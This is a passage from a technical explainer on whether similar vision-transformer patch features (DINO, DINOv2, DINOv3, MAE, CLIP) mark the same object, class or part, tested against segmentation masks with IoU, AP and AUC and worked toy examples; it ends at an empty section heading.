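# Testing whether similar patch features mark the same object, using segmentation masks

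## Patch features, similarity scores and object masks

Patch similarity measures how alike two small squares of an image are, using the numbers that a neural network computes for each square. Researchers use it to find objects in photographs, match points between pictures and study what vision models have learned. They often take a high similarity to mean that the two squares show the same thing. One way to test this assumption is to compare similarities with segmentation masks. A segmentation mask is the set of pixels that a person has marked as belonging to an object.

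### Cutting an image into patches

Most of the networks in question are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted them from the transformers that process text, with squares of an image in place of words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into squares $P$ pixels on a side, gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which applies Meta's DINOv3 model to electron-microscope images, offers typical numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch size of 16 give a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches, and the model returns 384 numbers for each. Those 384 numbers are the patch feature. Patch size varies a little between models: it is 14 pixels in DINOv2 and 16 in DINOv3.

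A colour patch of this size starts as 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A learned linear projection turns them into a vector of fixed length, and the model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that depends on where the patch sits in the grid. (DINOv3 adds position information differently, through the attention step described below.) The features can therefore reflect position as well as colour and texture, and two patches may have similar features partly because they sit in similar places. The model also adds a class token, a vector that corresponds to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

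### Attention, queries, keys and values

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller models and 24 in the size known as ViT-Large. One half of each layer processes every patch separately. The other half, attention, is where patches exchange information. For each patch the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key sets how much of the second patch's value flows into the first. Written for all patches at once, with $d$ the length of the vectors:

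$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so the output for a patch is a weighted average of the values of all patches, including its own. Each layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel with different matrices.

A patch on a dog's flank may contain only brown fur, but by the last layer its feature also reflects the dog's head and legs and the lawn behind it. This context lets a model give brown fur and brown carpet different features. A late feature therefore isn't evidence about the patch's 256 pixels alone.

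At every layer, a patch has a query, a key, a value and an output vector, or token, any of which can be used as its feature. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) compared them in DINO, a model trained without labels. Keys gave slightly cleaner results and were less sensitive to background clutter, although in the middle layers keys and queries had more positional bias than values and tokens. Features grouped mostly by location in shallow layers and by content in deep ones. Keys from the last layer became the usual choice because, according to the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), they localise better than queries or values.

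Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that this choice discards information. They compared patches by query, key and value in every head of every layer, on 4,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. Many heads in layers 8 to 10 picked out objects, while 4 of the 12 heads in the final layer did not. Keys were still the best single component for selecting useful heads, but an average of all three did better. The last layer can also be a poor default in the large version of DINOv2, where *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found that feature maps worsen after the middle layers, improve for a few layers and then fill with artefacts. A claim about "DINOv2 features" is therefore incomplete without the layer and the kind of feature.

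### Cosine similarity and the similarity map

The standard way to compare two patch features $x$ and $y$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 even though the second is twice as long. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors of 384 numbers are compared using the same arithmetic.

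To draw a similarity map, one chooses a patch, computes its cosine similarity with every other patch, and colours each square of the grid by the result. On a 14 by 14 grid, a map takes 195 comparisons, and the whole image contains 19,110 distinct pairs. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) print maps for images 4,096 pixels on a side, each with 65,536 patches. In the caption, they invite the reader to zoom in and ask "do you agree with DINOv3?" Much of the evidence for similarity maps has likewise consisted of a person looking at a picture and finding the bright area convincing.

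Looking at a similarity map is not enough to decide what its bright area should cover, because that depends on the task. *ReCoCo* (2026) compares its training method with an older one, iBOT, by drawing maps from the same starting patch. High similarity stays close to that patch with iBOT, but with ReCoCo it spreads over the whole object and reaches other objects of the same class. The paper presents this as an improvement, which it is for labelling every dog in a picture, but the same map is wrong for separating one dog from the dog beside it.

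### What the models learn from

Self-supervised models learn from images alone. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which two copies of a network process different random crops of one image. One copy, the student, adjusts its output to match that of the other, the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Since the teacher receives only large crops and the student receives small ones as well, the student must learn to predict the output for a whole scene from a fragment. The comparison uses the class token and does not involve objects or pairs of patches. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a second objective at the level of patches. Vision-language models learn from images paired with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, which trained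 on 400 million pairs of images and texts to match each image with its own text. DINO and CLIP both train without masks, but one would expect CLIP's features to favour distinctions that captions express, whereas DINO's features have no such tie to words.

Longer training can make patch similarities worse. When Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3's largest model, its accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising while its similarity maps deteriorated. The maps were smooth and well localised at 200,000 training steps, but by 600,000 a growing number of irrelevant patches scored high against the chosen patch. Gram anchoring addresses this by pushing the similarities between all pairs of patches back towards those produced by an earlier checkpoint. DINOv3 is therefore partly trained on patch similarities directly, with targets from its own earlier checkpoint and not from human annotation.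 Clean similarity maps within one image also do not guarantee good matches across views. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a variant of Gram anchoring greatly improved such matching in a mid-sized model, but not consistently in a larger one.

### Masks and their overlap

In a photograph of two dogs on a lawn, an instance mask contains the pixels of one dog, a class mask for "dog" contains the pixels of both, and a part mask contains, for example, the pixels of the left dog's tail. Patches on different dogs therefore share a class mask but not an instance mask, while patches on one dog's head and tail share an instance mask but not a part mask. ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, provides all three kinds of mask. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) uses them together to study when a model's features indicate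 that two patches belong to the same object.

People draw masks in pixels, while features come one per patch, so comparing them requires converting the pixel labels into patch labels. Singal gives each patch the label that most of its pixels have. For example, a patch with 130 pixels of dog and 126 of grass counts as dog. This convention is reasonable, but it causes errors along every outline, particularly for thin things such as tails.

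Once a mask and a prediction lie on the same grid, the usual score for their agreement is intersection over union (IoU), also known as Jaccard similarity. Suppose a method selects 80 patches as the dog, the true mask covers 100, and 60 patches are in both. The union is 80 + 100 − 60 = 120, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{60}{120} = 0.5$$

mIoU is the mean IoU over many classes or images. An IoU of 0.5 can be less bad than it sounds, since three quarters of the selected patches can be correct. But it would fail a common rule in object discovery. *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues, 2023) describes this rule, which counts a predicted box as correct only if its IoU with a true box is greater than 0.5. IoU also doesn't distinguish between types of mistake. If a dog covers 100 patches, a method that selects only 50 of them scores 0.5,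 and so does one that selects all 100 plus 100 patches of lawn.

### How similarity maps came to stand for objects

Researchers have read these maps as object maps since 2021, when the DINO paper by Caron and colleagues stated that self-supervised features "explicitly contain the scene layout and, in particular, object boundaries". To test this, they took the class token's attention in the last layer, kept the patches that held 60% of it as a mask, and compared that mask with human-drawn masks in the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. With 16-pixel patches, DINO reached an overlap of 45.9, where 100 is perfect. A model of the same design trained on class labels reached 27.3, and a random baseline reached 22.0, about half of DINO's score. DINO did much better than the labelled model, but its masks were still far from accurate outlines.

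Later work weakened the idea that DINO was special. Caron and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that the emergence of masks seemed to be common to self-supervised methods. *Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the same 60% rule to a dataset with part annotations and found overlaps comparable to DINO's in three other label-free models, MoCo, MAE and BEiT. *ViTAMINS* (2026), which trains with a different objective, still treats the question as open, and its example images show foreground distinct from background under every method compared.

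All of this concerned the class token's attention, which compares one query with the keys of the patches. The same year, Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) compared patches with one another in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, which introduced LOST, a method for finding objects without labels. They took the last-layer keys from DINO, started from one patch, and added others that were "highly correlated to it and thus likely to be part of the same object". They explicitly assumed that patches within an object correlate more with each other than with the background, and observed that DINO's keys satisfied this in practice. LOST placed a correct box in 64.0% of VOC 2012 images, against 46.2% for a baseline built on the class token's attention.

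Similarity maps of this kind have been a standard illustration since that result, but they suggest a more direct link between patch similarity and objects than the result supports. To find one correct box per image, a method only has to separate something in the foreground from the background. Highly similar patches need not belong to the same object, so the result is little evidence of how similarity would behave in a picture with two dogs. Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which separates foreground from background but does not divide the foreground into instances. Evidence from attention does not carry over to pairs of patches either. MAE did about as well as DINO in the *Teaching Matters* comparison, but when Singal trained a small classifier to judge from MAE's features whether two patches belonged to the same object, it barely beat guessing. Singal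 checked only one layer.

### Why the evidence has to come from outside

High cosine similarity between two feature vectors from the same network shows that they point in nearly the same direction, but not why. The patches may belong to one dog or to two, or they may share a texture, shading or a position in the grid. *AutoRASOR* takes similar features to mean that the material has a similar form. It supports this by noting that the coloured maps agree with human visual judgement, which is plausible for micrographs but is not a measurement. Singal points out that two patches drawn at random from one object usually lie close together, so a measure that only linked neighbouring patches would appear to recognise objects.

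Separating these explanations requires information about the image that is independent of the model, because further computation on the same features, such as clustering, only restates their similarity. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) contains a simple example. For ImageNet photographs with a single annotated object, it computes the cosine similarity of each patch with the class token and reports how often the highest-scoring patch falls inside the box around that object. This test is loose because the corners of a box usually contain background, and it uses only one patch per image. Masks permit a stricter test, which labels every patch and checks whether pairs with high similarity fall under the same mask more often than pairs with low similarity.

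## Choosing which kind of sameness the masks should test

Two patches can show the same concept in at least four senses: they may lie on the same individual object, on objects of the same class, on the same kind of part, or on the same material. A pair can match in some of these senses and not in others. For example, patches on the ears of two dogs match in class and part but not in individual object, and patches on a leather sofa and a leather handbag match only in material.

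The claim about individuals also has two versions, one within a single photograph and one across photographs. An instance mask covers only one photograph, so it can't show whether the same dog appears in another. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv3 to find in one image whatever a person has marked in another, and it tests classes ("dog"), parts ("dog ear") and individuals ("my dog") separately. The classes come from COCO and five other datasets, the parts from PASCAL-Part and PACO, and the individuals from PerMIS.

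In one of their comparisons, finer clusters matched parts better but whole objects worse. They grouped similar patches into clusters and used the best-matching cluster as the prediction. Coarse clusters reached an mIoU of 50.6 on COCO's objects and 31.1 on PASCAL-Part. Finer clusters of the same features lowered the COCO score to 42.8 and raised the PASCAL-Part score to 36.2.

### Pairs that can tell the claims apart

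Many pairs of patches don't help decide between these claims. Under nearly any definition of sameness, two patches on one dog's flank count as the same, and a patch of dog and a patch of grass count as different. A test made only of such pairs could give an excellent score without showing which kind of sameness the feature similarity reflects.

Tests for individuals and tests for classes both need pairs of patches from two objects of the same class. These pairs should count as different in a test for individuals and as the same in a test for classes. A test for parts can pair the heads of two dogs (same) and the head and leg of one dog (different). A test for materials can pair a wooden spoon with a wooden table (same) and the metal head of a hammer with its wooden handle (different).

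Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) built a test image on this principle in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* It contains two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. All four objects are red, so colour can't separate them. Telling the boat from the cars requires class or shape, and telling the different car from the identical pair requires finer detail. Matching patches on the identical cars differ mainly in position, so with exact duplicates, a test for individuals is largely a test of whether the features encode position. Natural photographs rarely contain exact duplicates, but a row of parked cars comes close.

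Singal builds three sets of patch pairs from ADE20K: two patches on one object, two patches on different objects of the same class, and one patch on a part and the other on the whole it belongs to. Keeping the sets separate lets us measure how often a model confuses one of these relations with another, which a single score over random pairs would hide.

### What five datasets annotate

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) outlines individual objects in everyday photographs. *COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) labels the same photographs with 91 more classes, called "stuff", for shapeless regions such as grass and sky. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) covers objects, stuff, parts and parts of parts, such as the rim of a car's wheel. *Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) adds masks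 of body parts to the PASCAL VOC 2010 photographs to make PASCAL-Part. *PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023) annotates 75 kinds of common object with their parts, colours and materials.

| Dataset | Same individual | Same class | Same part | Same material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Yes, outside crowds | Objects only | No | No |
| COCO-Stuff | Objects only, using COCO's masks | Objects and stuff | No | Walls, floors and ceilings only |
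| ADE20K | Yes | Objects and stuff | Yes, best in the validation images | No material masks |
| PASCAL-Part | Yes | Objects only | Yes | No |
| PACO | Yes | 75 kinds of object | Yes | 13 materials |

Even where this table has a "yes", some patches are best left out. In COCO, a patch outside every mask may still show an object, because Lin and colleagues collected no masks for windows, doors, mirrors and street signs, which they found ambiguous, or for hats and shoes, which were too numerous. Two unlabelled patches could therefore show a hat and a door, so it is safest to leave them out. Crowds are also best left out of a test for individuals. After segmenting 10 to 15 objects of one class in an image, the annotators marked the rest as a single segment, so two patches inside it may well lie on different people.

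COCO-Stuff fills most of these gaps and leaves only 6% of pixels unlabelled. But stuff classes such as grass have no clearly defined instances, so the masks don't show whether two patches of grass belong to the same object. A test for individual objects has to leave grass out or treat each region of it as one object.

For parts, ADE20K's 2,000 validation images are the better choice because the annotator marked parts exhaustively in them. In the training images, a missing part mask may only mean that nobody drew it. PASCAL-Part's list of parts varies between papers, so a score on it means little unless the list is given. Ramanathan and colleagues count 193 parts specific to an object class, Zhou and colleagues count 40 after merging labels such as left leg and right leg, and Cuttano and colleagues use a version with 56 parts in 15 categories.

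PACO gives each object one mask for all its parts of the same kind, so all four wheels of a car share a mask. These masks can test whether two patches both show a wheel of that car, but not whether they show the same wheel. PACO's material labels apply to a whole object or part, which works for a ceramic mug but less well for a handle made of both wood and metal.

PACO's video frames also carry labels for individual objects that recur across videos, and these labels are not fully independent of DINO. To find candidate matches, Ramanathan and colleagues used DINO to embed a crop of each object, then showed annotators its 16 nearest neighbours. People made the final decision, but they were less likely to see two views of the same mug together if DINO had placed those views far apart. The labels are therefore a poor choice for testing DINO itself, although the part masks don't have this problem.

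### From pixels to patches

Masks must go through the same resizing and cropping as the image before they can be compared with patches. Li and colleagues crop ADE20K images to 512 pixels on a side and pad them to 518, which gives a 37-by-37 grid of 14-pixel patches, 1,369 in total. When masks are resized, each new pixel should copy the label of the nearest old one, because averaging labels 2 and 4 would give 3, which may be an unrelated class.

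Each patch then takes its label from a majority vote among its pixels. When a patch contains more than two labels, the result can depend on the level at which pixels are counted. Suppose a patch of 256 pixels contains 80 pixels of the left dog, 70 of the right dog and 106 of grass. Dog wins by 150 to 106 if pixels are counted by class, but grass wins with 106 if they are counted by individual. The patch would then be labelled differently in the two tests, and part of the difference between their scores would come from converting pixel labels to patch labels. Choosing the class first, and then the individual or part within that class, avoids this.

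Patches that straddle an outline are a problem even when the vote is clear, because the feature reflects both sides but the label describes only one. One option is to keep only patches where one label covers, say, 90% of the pixels. This gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier, since it removes the places where a model is most likely to go wrong. It also removes small objects, because most of their patches straddle an outline. It seems fairest to report the score with and without this filter, along with the share of patches dropped.

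Thin parts can disappear entirely from the part test, even if an annotator drew them carefully. A tail 5 pixels wide that runs straight through a 16-pixel patch covers only 80 of the patch's 256 pixels, so the patch is labeled as the lawn behind it.

A check by Caesar and colleagues gives some idea of the loss under better conditions. They divided each image from two older datasets into about 1,000 small regions that follow visible edges, gave each region its majority label, and laid the original object masks back on top. The result matched the original labels on 98.3% of pixels in one dataset and 98.4% in the other. The loss should be larger for square patches, which ignore edges and have no object masks to correct them. Patch size therefore limits how high any score against pixel masks can be.

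### Is a saddle part of the horse?

Masks also depend on labelling choices that the image doesn't settle. Zhou and colleagues define a part as a component of an object with some functional meaning. By that definition a saddle on a horse is a separate object, but an annotator with no label for saddles may trace it as horse or leave it unlabelled. PACO, however, lists the saddle as a part of a bicycle. If a model's features separate a patch on the saddle from one on the horse's flank, the pair counts as an error when the saddle is labelled as horse and as a success when it is labelled as a separate object.

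Part names require similar choices. PACO lists ten parts for a dog, including head, nose, eye and ear, and allows part masks to overlap. A patch where the head and nose masks overlap has two correct labels, so the test needs a rule for whether it matches a patch on the forehead. PACO also treats a dog's leg and a chair's leg as different parts because they look so different, which turns 200 part names into 456 object-specific parts. Under the 200 shared names, a model would lose points for separating the two legs. *Self-Supervised Learning of Object Parts for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) lists in its appendix the 111 part labels it uses from ADE20K's street scenes. The list separates left arm from right arm, and "cloud" from "clouds". The second distinction is surely an accident of naming, and it is reasonable to merge such labels before the test.

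Even one person labels images inconsistently over time. Zhou and colleagues asked ADE20K's single expert annotator to redo 61 images after six months. On average, the new labels matched the old ones on 82.4% of pixels. Differences in outline affected 5.7% of pixels, differences in naming 6.0%, and objects missing from one of the two versions 5.9%. In one image, the annotator labelled the same region "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other.

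Scores for pairs of patches can exceed 82.4%, because two patches inside a region still share a label if the whole region changes from snow to ground. An object missing from the labels affects the scores more, because its patches are labeled as part of whatever lies behind it. Still, with this much variation in the labels, a difference of one or two points between models is weak evidence unless it holds across many images.

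### Two dogs and 66 pairs

An invented example shows how much the choice of mask matters. An image has 12 patches, which make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. Four patches are on grass and four are on each of two dogs, with one on the dog's head and three on its body. Similarity is 0.8 within a dog, 0.75 between the dogs, 0.7 within the grass and 0.2 between dog and grass. A method labels a pair "same" if its similarity is above 0.5.

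| Pair | Number | Similarity | Class masks | Instance masks | Part masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog, same part | 6 | 0.8 | same | same | same |
| One dog, head and body | 6 | 0.8 | same | same | different |
| Two dogs, same part | 10 | 0.75 | same | different | same |
| Two dogs, head and body | 6 | 0.75 | same | different | different |
| Grass and grass | 6 | 0.7 | same | same | same |
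| Dog and grass | 32 | 0.2 | different | different | different |

The part masks here are shared across dogs, so both heads count as one part, and the grass counts as a single region throughout. The method calls every pair "same" except the 32 between dog and grass, which makes 34. Precision is the share of those 34 that the masks also count as the same:

$$\text{class: } \frac{34}{34} = 100\% \qquad \text{instance: } \frac{18}{34} \approx 53\% \qquad \text{part: } \frac{22}{34} \approx 65\%$$

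Recall is the percentage of matching pairs, as defined by the masks, that the method finds. It is 100% in all three cases because the method never rejects a pair that matches under any of the masks. Reporting only recall would therefore hide the difference between the cases.

Smaller choices also change the score. If the test for individuals leaves out grass, precision falls from 53% to 12/28, or 43%. If each dog has its own head and body masks, as in PACO's segmentation task, part precision falls from 65% to 12/34, or 35%.

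Accuracy, the share of all 66 pairs judged correctly, would make the instance result look better than it is. The method gets 50 pairs right (76%), but always answering "different" would get 48 right (73%). Li and colleagues report almost the same baseline, 72.6%, for their pairs from ADE20K.

At a threshold of 0.78, only the 12 pairs of patches from the same dog count as "same". Instance precision rises to 100%, with a recall of 12/18 (67%). Class precision stays at 100%, but class recall drops to 12/34 (35%). A researcher could therefore use the same similarities to report a perfect class detector at the lower threshold or a precise detector of individuals at 0.78. To avoid this, the researcher has to fix the claim and the type of mask before computing any score, and choose the threshold on other images.

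## Checking whether similar pairs of patches share a mask

The most direct test of patch similarity checks whether pairs of patches on one mask score higher than pairs on different masks. It has four steps:

1. Draw patches at random from an image and list all the pairs they form.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair.
3. Label each pair "same" or "different" using the chosen type of mask.
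4. Sort the pairs from most to least similar, then lower a threshold through the list and count the right and wrong "same" answers at each stop.

Sampling keeps the number of pairs manageable. A 37-by-37 grid of patches has 936,396 distinct pairs. Li and colleagues draw 64 patches from each image, which gives 2,016 pairs.

### Precision-recall and ROC curves

Each threshold gives one value of precision and one of recall, and plotting these values against each other gives the precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) summarises the curve in one number. With $P_n$ and $R_n$ the precision and recall at the $n$th threshold,

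$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate, or recall, against the false positive rate, the share of "different" pairs that the method wrongly calls "same". The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random "same" pair has a higher similarity than a random "different" pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

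In the invented picture of two dogs on grass, the instance masks count 18 pairs as the same and 48 as different. The 12 pairs within one dog have a similarity of 0.8, so they outrank all 48 "different" pairs. The 6 grass pairs, at 0.7, outrank the 32 pairs of dog and grass but not the 16 pairs that join the two dogs, which have a similarity of 0.75. Therefore

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{12 \times 48 + 6 \times 32}{18 \times 48} \approx 0.89 \qquad \mathrm{AP} = \frac{12}{18}\times 1 + \frac{6}{18}\times\frac{18}{34} \approx 0.84$$

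With class masks, both scores are 1, because every "same" pair outranks every pair of dog and grass.

### Base rates and easy pairs

The base rate is the fraction of pairs that show the same object according to the masks. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 at any base rate, but an AP roughly equal to the base rate. An AP of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance if half the pairs show the same object, but a good result if only 5% do.

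Precision depends on the base rate $\pi$ in the same way. With TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates,

$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose a method finds 80% of the "same" pairs and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. Its precision is 89% at a base rate of 50%, 75% at the 27.4% of Li and colleagues' pairs, and 30% at a base rate of 5%. The base rate also affects how to interpret accuracy. Singal trains on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs from each image. On pairs balanced like that, guessing is right half the time, so an accuracy of 75% would be a real gain. On Li and colleagues' pairs, it would be only slightly better than answering "different" every time, which is right 72.6% of the time.

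AUC depends on which "different" pairs are included, though not on how many. In the dog example, leaving out the pairs of dog and grass lowers the AUC from 0.89 to 0.67. Leaving out the pairs of grass patches as well raises it to 1, because pairs within a dog are always more similar than pairs across dogs, if only by 0.05. The similarities are identical in all three cases, so an AUC means little without a description of the pairs used to compute it.

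Distance alone can also produce a high score. For COCO objects of the same category, *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.79 from ranking pairs only by how close they are in the image. The study removes this advantage by including equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs at every offset, such as three patches down and one across. Singal sorts pairs into bins by distance or object size, measures the effect of interest within each bin, and averages the results.

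Large objects can also dominate the score, because an object covering 100 patches contributes 4,950 "same" pairs, while one covering 10 patches contributes 45. Averaging AUC over images, as *Objects as Addresses* and *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) do, at least prevents a few images from dominating the result. It also avoids comparing similarity values from different images, which may have different typical levels.

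### STEGO and class labels

Hamilton, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test using class labels in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation by Distilling Feature Correspondences*. They were developing STEGO, which trains a small network on DINO's features to segment images without labels, and wanted to know whether the similarities between DINO's features were a good enough signal to learn from. For two images, or one image paired with itself, they computed $F_{hwij}$, the cosine similarity between the feature at position $(h,w)$ in the first and the feature at position $(i,j)$ in the second. They set $L_{hwij}$ to 1 where the two positions had the same class label and to 0 elsewhere. They then used $F$ as a score for predicting $L$ on COCO-Stuff and drew precision-recall curves.

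DINO found 50% of the same-class pairs at a precision of 90%. It did much better than both MoCoV2, an earlier self-supervised model, and a conditional random field kernel, which scores two pixels by how close they are in colour and position. DINO's features therefore contain class information beyond colour and position. STEGO's features did even better, although STEGO learned from DINO's similarities and did not use the labels.

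A precision of 90% is a stricter standard when fewer pairs share a class. If 30% of pairs share a class, the method wrongly accepts 2.4% of pairs from different classes, compared with only 0.6% if 10% do. At this threshold, it also misses half of the same-class pairs. The test uses class labels, so it doesn't check whether two patches belong to the same individual object.

In an appendix, Hamilton and colleagues looked at the strongest matches between each image and its nearest neighbours to see which classes DINO confused. It mixed up appliances with furniture, windows with walls, and two "food" classes, one listed among objects and the other among stuff. STEGO later made the same errors. They leave open whether the features or the class list caused the confusion. For the two food classes, the list seems the more likely cause.

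### Two dots on a photograph

In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) compared patch similarity with both object masks and human behaviour. They showed 72 students COCO photographs marked with two dots and asked whether both dots lay on the same object. Each of the 255 photographs had four versions, with the dots close or far apart and on the same or different objects, which made 1,020 trials. The distances were the same whether the dots lay on the same object or different ones, so the students couldn't answer from distance alone. They were right 90% of the time.

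For each trial, Adeli and colleagues compared the patch under the outer dot with every other patch and used AUC to score how well the similarities matched the object's mask. They measured similarity with dot products, which depend on vector length as well as direction. Queries from the base version of DINOv2 had the highest AUC, 0.877. Its keys reached 0.870 and its values 0.770. MAE, a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches, reached 0.850, DINO reached 0.800, and two convolutional networks reached about 0.61.

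These scores show that similarity separates an object from the rest of the picture fairly well. They show less about how well similarity separates that object from the one under the other dot, because the "different" patches come from everywhere outside the mask, including the background.

A simple algorithm was used to predict people's reaction times. It started from the central dot and added neighbouring patches that were similar to the region so far, lowering its similarity threshold at each step. The predicted reaction time was the number of steps it needed to reach the outer dot. The best rank correlation with the students' average times was 0.252, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the convolutional networks. Distance slowed the students only when both dots were on the same object, but it slowed the algorithm whether or not they were. This is weak evidence that patch similarity resembles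 human grouping.

The same group returned to these trials in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), using nine models and a true cosine similarity. They trained a small network to predict reaction times from the features of the two patches. DINOv3's predictions correlated with the students' times at 0.348, while the times of two halves of the students correlated with each other at only 0.42. Models whose cosine maps had a higher AUC against the masks also predicted reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine. However, several of the models are closely related, so they don't provide nine independent pieces of evidence.

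They also trained a network of the same kind to label pairs of dots "same" or "different", using about 30,000 extra pairs on COCO images. It was right 91.9% of the time with DINOv3, 89.0% with DINOv2, 80.7% with MAE and 76.5% with DINO. Two transformers trained on class labels reached 72.2% and 70.6%. DINOv3 was slightly more accurate than the students, though the students had to answer quickly without moving their eyes.

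These accuracies come from training on masks, so they don't measure cosine similarity directly. But when Adeli and colleagues fine-tuned four label-trained models to reproduce DINOv3's cosine similarities between patches, the accuracy of the network trained on masks rose by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points.

### Li and colleagues' IsSameObject probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether two patches lie on the same object, which they call *IsSameObject*. They compared four designs, in which $x$ and $y$ are the patch features, $W$ is a learned matrix, $b$ is a learned number, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

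| Probe | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$ |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma(x^{\top}Wy + b)$, with $W$ diagonal |
| Quadratic | $\sigma(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y + b)$ |
| Pointwise | $p^{\top}q$, with $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c x + b)$ and $q = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c y + b)$ |

The linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the two scores, so it cannot represent whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose a pair on the left dog and a pair on the right dog both pass the threshold. Swapping one patch between them gives two mixed pairs, each with one patch from each dog. The mixed pairs' scores add up to the same total as the original pairs' scores, so at least one mixed pair must also pass.

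The quadratic probes multiply numbers in one patch's feature by numbers in the other's. The diagonal version multiplies only numbers in the same position, while the full version can multiply any number in one feature by any number in the other. In the full version, $W_2$ is $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped, so swapping the patches doesn't change the output. The pointwise probe predicts a label for each patch, either a class or an individual object, and then computes the probability that the labels agree.

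If $x$ and $y$ have length one and $W$ is the identity matrix, $x^{\top}Wy$ is their cosine similarity. A quadratic probe is therefore a kind of cosine similarity with weights learned from masks, and these weights can reverse the result. For example, a feature might have two numbers, one for the part (3 for a head, −3 for a leg) and one for the individual (1 for the left dog, −1 for the right).

| Pair | Features | Cosine | Probe with weights 0 and 1 |
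|---|---|---|---|
| Left head, right head | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | −1 |
| Left head, left leg | (3, 1) and (−3, 1) | −0.8 | 1 |

Cosine similarity groups the two heads, while the probe groups the head and leg of one dog. The features contain information about which dog each patch belongs to, but the number for the part is larger, so it has more effect on cosine similarity.

Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K at every layer of DINOv2-Large. From the middle layers onward, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. It beat the diagonal version, which suggests the information is spread over combinations of dimensions. It also beat the probe based on classes, so it seems to use more than class information. The table below gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at each model's best layer and the share of the baseline's errors it removes.

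| Model | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% |
| ViT-Large trained on class labels | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

The baseline answers "different" for every pair and is right 72.6% of the time, so it makes 27.4 errors per 100 pairs. For DINOv2-Large, the share removed is

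$$\frac{90.2 - 72.6}{100 - 72.6} = \frac{17.6}{27.4} \approx 64\%$$

The DINOv2-Large probe still gets about one pair in ten wrong. A second baseline, which learns a single threshold on distance, reaches 77.16% accuracy, higher than MAE's score. It is unclear from the paper whether this distance is measured in the image or between feature vectors. The DINOv2-Large probe makes about 57% fewer errors than this baseline.

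Li and colleagues conclude that MAE represents object membership poorly, but Adeli and colleagues' 2026 results suggest otherwise. Their trained network made 61% fewer errors than guessing with MAE, and 41% to 44% fewer with the label-trained transformers. The two studies disagree sharply about MAE, although they agree closely about label-trained models. They used different model sizes, images and layers, but the form of the probe may also matter. Singal's probe, which barely beat guessing on MAE, was bilinear like Li and colleagues', whereas Adeli and colleagues used a two-layer network. It therefore seems too early to say that MAE lacks information about object membership.

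### Identical cars in middle and late layers

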